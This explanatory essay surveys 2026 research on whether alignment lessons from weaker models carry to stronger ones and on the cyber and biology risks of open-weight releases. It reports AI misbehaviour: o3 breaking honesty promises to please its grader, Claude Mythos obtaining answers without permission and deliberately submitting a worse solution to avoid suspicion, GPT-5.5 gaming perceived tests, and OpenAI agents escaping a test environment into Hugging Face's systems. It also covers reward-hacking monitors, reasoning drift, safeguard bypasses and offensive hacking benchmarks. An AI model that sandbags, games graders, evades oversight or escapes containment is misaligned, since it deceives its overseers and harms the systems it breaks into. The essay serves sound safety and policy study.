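*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most systematic test of whether fixes carry over to larger models. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), invented facts and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about half an hour of training on a single chip, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

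Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also excluded methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

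For all ten failures, the leading method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. They also mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns.

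When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A single high score on a small model is therefore poor evidence of how a fix will perform on a larger one, and the fix is more likely to last if researchers have tested it against several versions of the problem.

The increase in size was also modest. The biggest of the original models had 7 billion weights, so none of the larger ones in this test can have had more than about 33 billion. Chen and colleagues did run agents on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, and those agents reduced all ten failures together. But the agents were searching for new methods on the large models, so their success shows that the search procedure works at that size, not that the earlier fixes would have worked there.

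The same is true of the test on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, though Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. Sonnet 5 was also barely weaker than the model it was training. On an index of general ability, it scored 156 and the early Opus 158, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the gap is wide.

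Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious omission because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models more capable. A fix that works on a finished small model might wear off during the next stage of a larger model's training.

An earlier project had less success when it applied its method to new tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. If a secondary account, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, is right,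 the method scored 0.94 on maths tasks but only 0.47 on code.

### A tendency that grew during training

A model can behave well in training because it aims to do what its developers want, or because it aims for a high score from the grader, the automated process that marks its work. The two aims look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

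Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. If a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, the copies should act differently.

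Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this test to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
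|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested only the early version would have seen a fairly small effect and could reasonably have given it low priority. In the late version, what the model had learned about its grader largely determined whether it kept its word. Højmark and colleagues found a similar rise across 14 programming evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The size of the rise varied across evaluations, and these were internal OpenAI versions that customers never used.

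This is evidence against relying on a single early model, but early models can still be useful. The effect was already present in the early version, and two measurements were enough to reveal that it was growing. It also appeared in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, where the documents shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after the model had been trained to cheat on tests. Outsiders with this method could therefore have found the tendency in a published model, but they couldn't have told from that model alone how strong it would become in the next.

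Researchers might also have picked a model that didn't have the problem. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a training course, repeated the test on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or OpenAI's training may have been unusual. Either way, a researcher who had relied on Olmo, the most thoroughly documented open model, would have been reassured about a problem that existed in another model.

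### Why training makes some traits spread

Researchers would face fewer such surprises if they understood what makes a trait grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are among the co-authors.

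The basic idea resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / average w

Here, s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and w is the factor by which training makes that output more or less likely. Their covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive when the outputs that training favours also tend to show the trait. A trait can therefore spread without being directly rewarded, because it tends to accompany something that earns reward. In a simple simulation, traits positively correlated with the reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, although the reward rule stayed the same. The study then tested the equation on small language models.

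A trait that training favors only slightly can become common if training keeps favoring it. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers show some trait, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.5. The share of answers showing the trait rises to about 2% after two rounds, 7% after five, 37% after ten and 97% after twenty. A tester who recorded only how common the trait was after two rounds would probably have ignored it. Measuring the multiplier as well would have let the tester predict the later rise, provided that the multiplier stayed constant.

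This suggests that a lesson about what training favours will usually last longer than a description of one model. For example, a developer might find that its model rarely tries to please its grader, but that this kind of training favours models that do. The next version may try to please its grader more often, but the finding about training could still be true, and the developer would know to look for the trait before it became common.

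The variety of training tasks may be especially important. A trick that exploits one programming test is useful only on that test, whereas working out what the grader wants can help on almost any task. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a toy model, sufficiently varied training can make pleasing the grader dominant by the end even when it is very unlikely at the start. If real training works the same way, a weak model trained on a narrow set of tasks could avoid this problem while a successor trained on more varied tasks develops it. Developers can make the weak model's training more like its successor's before drawing conclusions from it, but only as far as the weak model is able to learn.

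### Whether tools and tests keep working

Some tools have kept working after further training of the model they were built for. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Qu, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks patterns in a coding model's internal activity. It was built using an early version of the model, without any examples of the model's own cheating. Reinforcement learning then made cheating more common, and the unchanged monitor could detect it in the later version and show where in an answer it occurred. However, the two versions probably had similar internal workings because they came from the same model. A model trained from scratch would represent things differently, so its developer could reuse the method but would probably have to build the monitor again.

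Other monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which has been a convenient way to catch bad behaviour because the text is in ordinary language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) found that this reasoning can drift into strange or apparently meaningless wording during reinforcement learning, specifically when a model is learning to do something the original model couldn't. The paper also proves that developers can't limit this drift without limiting the reward the model can earn. A monitor that reads reasoning may therefore work well on today's models and get worse as training adds new abilities.

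Testing before release faces a similar problem, because more capable models are better at noticing tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which the model obtained a task's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also saw GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and give the answer that would look better. An evaluation that assumes models can't do this will rate such models too favorably.

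Evaluators are trying to keep up by improving the auditing models too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and discover behaviours that the researchers had hidden in those models' instructions. After training, it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as an auditor. It also worked on harder targets, models whose hidden behaviour had been built into the weights by fine-tuning. But Rosu and Wang cite another study in which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed against models hardened against them.

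Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, now ranks evaluations second to research into how scheming might arise. It made the change because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", as it wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026*. Developers still need evaluations to learn what is wrong with a model they are about to release, but they should not assume that a clean result also applies to the model that replaces it.

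Incident reporting depends less on how models work. Watching for unexpected misuse served OpenAI well with GPT-3, and it is worth continuing even after a particular kind of misuse has stopped mattering. A channel set up to report a weak model's failures can also be used to report a strong model's failures. But it records failures only after they have happened and someone has noticed them.

A more ambitious practice is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. One plan is to build a safety case for each generation of AI research agents, giving the agents more of the research as the evidence accumulates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Chen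 and colleagues, who had benchmarks to check their agents, cite the same paper to warn that people can miss the agents' errors when they have to judge the research themselves. A practice that worked on measurable problems could then give false confidence about problems that depend on human judgment.

### Gradual change or a sudden break

These results bear on an older disagreement about whether there will be any warning before the failures that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that many of the hardest problems won't appear until systems are powerful enough to be dangerous. Humanity would then have to succeed on its first real attempt, because nobody could try again after a failure. On this view, a developer can fix every flaw in a series of weak models and still be unprepared for the problems of a stronger one.

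Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, is much more positive about present systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that most current models seem to him "pretty well aligned", but that he remains very worried about future ones.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky was conflating two claims. Christiano agreed that people must get the first critical attempt right, but not that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. OpenAI's belief that AGI will arrive gradually supports a similar conclusion, because each system should be enough like the last for experience to help.

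Lessons from weaker models are hard to apply to stronger ones because the two differ in circumstances as well as ability. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI system could succeed in acting against people's wishes. His proposal is first to make sure that a system follows instructions in safe situations, where it couldn't succeed. Its good behaviour then has to extend to the dangerous ones, which nobody can test safely. A weak model may never face a dangerous situation. If it behaves well only because misbehaving would get it nowhere, its record looks the same as a trustworthy model's.

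There is some evidence that training changes models smoothly. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found, across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, that the main changes to a model's weights followed a nearly straight line. Final weights estimated from a short early stretch of training kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But this result is about reasoning, and smooth changes in weights can still produce a fast change in behaviour. The trait in the earlier example went from 7% of answers to 97% under constant pressure. Whether that counts as gradual depends partly on what researchers measure.

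Forecasting failures would be a better test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the failures of one generation of models from what researchers knew about the previous one. Human researchers could do the same by publishing, before a new model is trained, a list of the failures they expect and how common each will be, then comparing it with what testers find. If the dangerous failures are mostly stronger versions of earlier ones, the forecasts should be roughly right and improve with practice. If serious failures keep appearing that nobody could find in the previous generation, even when they went back and looked, lessons from weak models are worth much less.

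A second test could use Højmark and colleagues' method, which they think could measure other tendencies that are hard to study because models recognise when they're being tested. Researchers could, for instance, fine-tune one copy of a model on documents saying that humans check everything it does, and another on documents saying that nobody does. If the difference between the copies widened sharply from one generation of models to the next, that would support Yudkowsky's side, while a difference that stayed small, or grew slowly enough to predict, would support Christiano's.

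One serious failure that came without warning would be strong evidence that lessons from weaker models don't hold for stronger ones. A long run of accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that they do, because someone who expects the lessons to stop holding when AI systems can overpower their developers also expects the forecasts to be accurate until then.

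## Whether a low-stakes period exists and when it ends

The case for early release depends on a low-stakes period, when the worst harm a released model could do is small and recoverable. The period has to last long enough for outsiders to study the models and for developers to use their findings. People often confuse this period with the open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed ones.

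The lag between closed and open models helps defenders. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can share the model with trusted people so they can prepare before an open model catches up, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But the length of the lag doesn't measure how dangerous the models are, since the same lag can separate two harmless models or two very dangerous ones.

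Suppose open models always trail closed models by six months, and a closed model first becomes able to carry out devastating cyberattacks in January. Open models reach the same level in July, which ends the low-stakes period for hacking. The following January, open models are still six months behind, and defenders can still use the lag to prepare for the newest closed models. But by then, anyone will have been able to download a dangerous model for six months.

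The stakes also depend on which model a developer releases. If a company released a small model in 2027 that was no more capable than the models of 2024, the argument for early release would still apply to it, however dangerous the strongest models had become.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did as well, and count the time between them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a lag in hacking ability of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, takes its figure from Epoch's own index of hacking ability. In December,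 Raschka (2026) measured general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that the company Artificial Analysis builds from many benchmarks.

| Measurement | What it tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
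| Raschka, December | Index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | Index of general ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The choice of test explains much of the variation, since AISI got two quite different figures for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. On 70 separate tasks testing skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. A long attack also requires planning and persistence, and AISI couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or persistence. AISI treats the simulated attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

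The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted to. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until another open model overtakes it. Epoch AI's figure seems to include some of this time after release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as a comparison between "today's best open-weight model" and the closed models of six to seven months ago. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 two months before they wrote. Counting only up to that launch would give a lag of four or five months, much closer to AISI's result.

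Open models may also lag by different amounts in hacking and in general ability. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders might therefore have more time than his figures suggest, but only if companies share their unreleased models with them.

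It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest it is, but the recent ones come from only two models. Raschka's figures, measured at each model's release, show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. AISI also warns that its results can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

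None of these figures account for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which may partly make up for the open model being several months behind.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded GLM-5.2 after its release on 16 June 2026 and ran it on CAISI's own servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking ability.

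The individual scores show how easily a different choice of tests could have produced a different lag:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21% | 57% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91% | 93% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | nearly 100% |

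Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so that test can't show whether open models have caught up. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't have trained on the answers, which makes it more revealing. This may be one reason other testers were more impressed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities.

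GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building an attack without a stated harmful purpose.

In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest closed models, which they tested without outer safeguards to measure their full ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models.

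An attacker with Kimi K3 could therefore sometimes take over a small, badly defended network after getting initial access to it. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. So in July the best open model still fell well short of the ability that had made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview.

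### GLM-5.3

That changed within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai also said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel.

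*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the results of Z.ai's own tests:

| Model | CyberGym (finding flaws) | ExploitBench (exploiting them) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting flaws. Its ExploitBench score was still close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored about three points higher on Z.ai's version of the test than on CAISI's.

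Two weeks is a short time to prepare. Even Chrome's developers, the fastest in Project Zero's comparison of browsers, took an average of 30 days to release a fix after a flaw was reported. Z.ai also used the delay to work on safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen say these included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training changes the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

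Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, after the weights were out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They thought the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but other testers also found the model unusually capable.

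One of them was the security company Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a longer lag than the comparison with Mythos Preview does.

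Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the high scores. In a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 had apparently memorised much of the original code. Recalled code played a part in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this won't help it find a flaw that has always been there. Closed models do this too, so it affects both sides of the comparison between open and closed models.

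Epoch AI's test was closer to what an attacker would do. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from public patches that hadn't yet reached users. One attack let a malicious website take files from visitors' computers. Working backwards from a patch in this way used to require a skilled person, and the model makes that skill much cheaper.

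Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so defenders had nearly five months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Project Glasswing showed that this was long enough to find thousands of serious flaws, but not to fix most of those reported to open-source maintainers.

### How published weights can become more capable

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2 instead of training a new base model. It wrote in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "scaling post-training is all we did". The company used reinforcement learning to train the model on long programming tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. AI agents built some of these workspaces because Z.ai's staff couldn't make enough.

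Z.ai deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws improved more than the company had intended. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which launched two months earlier.

A developer that had set its limit for publication at 50% on ExploitBench would have considered GLM-5.2 safe by a wide margin. By August, further training had taken a model with the same base past that limit. Anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2 in June, so in principle somebody else could have made the same improvement. A test before release can therefore show what a model can do now, but not the most it could do after others train it further. OpenAI fine-tunes a model as an attacker might, which gives a better estimate, though that estimate also depends on the training methods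 of the time.

Few people could repeat what Z.ai did, because GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and training it takes expensive hardware, specialist staff and thousands of good practice tasks. A government or a large company could, and if it published the improved model, everyone else would have it too.

While developers keep releasing better open models, attackers have little reason to improve an old one. Improvements to old models become a more serious problem if releases stop. If every developer agreed to publish nothing above a certain level of ability, people would still have the last models released below that level and could keep training them with better methods. A limit on releases therefore needs to be well below the level of ability that people fear, and the GLM models suggest that a factor of two on a benchmark may not be a large enough margin.

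### Documented harm so far

These tests measure what open models could do, not how much damage people have done with them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought at first that GLM-5.3 had made little difference, and more than a month after its weights came out he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden disaster.

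In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October. By then, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures had become known as "Black October", emergency response teams were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had suffered a major security incident. Lambert still largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works at great expense.

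These events don't show how much harm open models have done. Many of the disclosures came from people trying to fix software, and attackers may have used closed models or no AI at all. In a more specific case, researchers at the security firm Dream found in August that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. But an open-source agent is a program that directs a model, which may be open or closed.

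Closed models have also caused incidents. In one of the best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI agents running on a closed model escaped from their environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help.

The lack of documented harm is more reassuring about common harms than about rare catastrophes. If GLM-5.3 had made ordinary cybercrime several times more common, companies would probably have noticed within a few months. But if a release created a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, spread evenly, there would still be a 98% chance of getting through the first two months without one, so two months without a catastrophe tells us little about whether the risk is that high or close to zero.

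Harm can also go unnoticed for a long time, since developers can't monitor how people use an open model. And GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of Lambert's claim about April, because by the time its weights came out, large companies had spent months fixing flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. If attackers had got the same ability in April, they would have been attacking software that nobody had searched in this way.

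There is also evidence against the more alarming predictions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to customers in April, but with its safeguards on.

For hacking, the low-stakes period was probably ending by the autumn of 2026, at least for the strongest open models. People could download a model that builds working attacks on widely used software. Most of the damage such a model makes possible still seemed recoverable, but it would be hard to call that damage small.

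### Biology

Even a small chance of a biological attack would raise the stakes, because an attack could start a pandemic and the deaths would be irreversible. The damage from a cyberattack can often be repaired, for example when a company restores its files from a backup.

Open models also appear to be a short time behind closed ones in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or an attack. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

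Even if a model's answers are correct, a novice may not be able to use them to make a weapon. Laboratory work depends on practical skills, materials and equipment that a model can't supply. To measure how much a model helps, researchers would need to give novices the same harmless laboratory task, let some use the model and others only the internet, and compare how many succeeded. Exam scores and refusal rates are poor substitutes for such a trial.

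OpenAI's 2025 tests of its fine-tuned gpt-oss were more direct, but their reassuring result is now out of date as a guide to open models in general. Epoch AI's general index puts gpt-oss-120b at 141 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 152. That 11-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Moonshot has since released stronger models. These newer models aren't necessarily dangerous in biology, but the 2025 result can no longer show that they're safe.

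The lag also helps defenders less in biology. In four to seven months, a software company can find and patch many flaws. Vaccines can take years, as Amodei pointed out, and nobody can prepare one in advance for every possible pathogen. Companies that make synthetic DNA can start screening their orders sooner, but how much this would help is still unclear.

Whether the low-stakes period has ended is therefore much less clear for biology than for hacking. That uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution in biology, because people may not learn that the period is over until an attack has done irreversible harm.

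### Who could declare the period over

A developer who accepts the argument for early release has to stop publishing weights at some point, and Greenblatt's conditions are one attempt to say when. But one company stopping wouldn't end the supply of open models. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable systems, and American companies such as Amazon publish weights too.

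The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will publish something dangerous by mistake, and the others' caution can't make up for it. If seven developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 52%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

Developers may agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether to release it openly. Anthropic treated Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws as a reason to restrict access. Z.ai argued that a similar ability in GLM-5.3 justified open release, because maintainers of open-source software and small security teams need the same tools as the partners of a few large companies.

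Governments have more power than any single developer. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

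A ban by China alone would have a limited effect on the lag. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model in December was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If Chinese companies had never released their models, attackers would have had to use one about three months further behind. A ban imposed in December wouldn't have set them back even that far, because the Chinese weights were already public.

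American restrictions on closed models have no direct effect on Chinese releases. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the US government limited access to Anthropic's two strongest models in June, and that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. That month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking tools out of malicious hands. They were telling organisations to prepare instead.

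Government testers could at least warn that a particular model is too dangerous, but so far their assessments have mostly come too late to affect a model's release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the weights came out, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the planned release. Kimi K3 was an exception, because Moonshot offered the model through its own service before publishing the weights. British and American testers had a week to examine it, and their results appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

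## Learning the same lessons without publishing weights

British and American testers learned a good deal about Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot published its weights. What they could learn without the weights is not a reason to publish them, so only lessons that researchers would have missed with the next-best form of access count in favor of early release.

Suppose researchers with a model's weights would find 100 important flaws. If they could find 70 of these through an ordinary interface and 20 more through private access to the model's internal workings, publishing the weights would help them find only ten more. A developer should weigh the benefit of finding those ten, rather than all 100, against the harm of publication. That benefit might still justify a release.

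### What an interface leaves out

An ordinary interface is enough for some questions but not others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to audit other models. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model it could see.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the model barely helped, because the answer depends on the model's outputs and the auditor mostly needed more of them. In another task, the auditor tried to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors that saw only the model's final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

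The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With 3,000 replies and no access to the model's internal activity, auditors averaged 0.90. With 100 replies and the activity at one layer of the model, they averaged 0.92. With 3,000 replies and one layer, they averaged 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing.

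A company could supply one layer's activity through an interface and keep its weights private. For this task, that could give researchers most of the benefit of looking inside a model without downloading it. But even with every layer and all the data, the auditors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

Other flaws may be much harder to find from outside. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only an interface did not. This is good evidence that deep access helps find flaws, but weaker evidence that publishing weights does, since most open-weight releases don't include the training data.

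### Private access for researchers and governments

Companies can give selected outsiders much deeper access to a closed model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what a company can offer, including a version without refusal training, versions saved at different points in training, and the ability to fine-tune the model. At the deepest level, researchers can examine and change the model's internal activity through a special interface or at the company's offices, so the weights never leave the company's control.

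Getting access to a model from the company is in some ways better for researchers than downloading open weights. The company can show them its own test results and describe the training data. They also study the model the company is about to sell, so they don't have to ask whether a lesson from a weaker model applies to it.

In practice, few people get such access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide whether to give outsiders access and often limit them to an ordinary interface. The paper's examples of deeper access are tests by CAISI and AISI, and pilot projects with the research organisations METR and Apollo Research.

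Outside testers also get little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can work on it for years.

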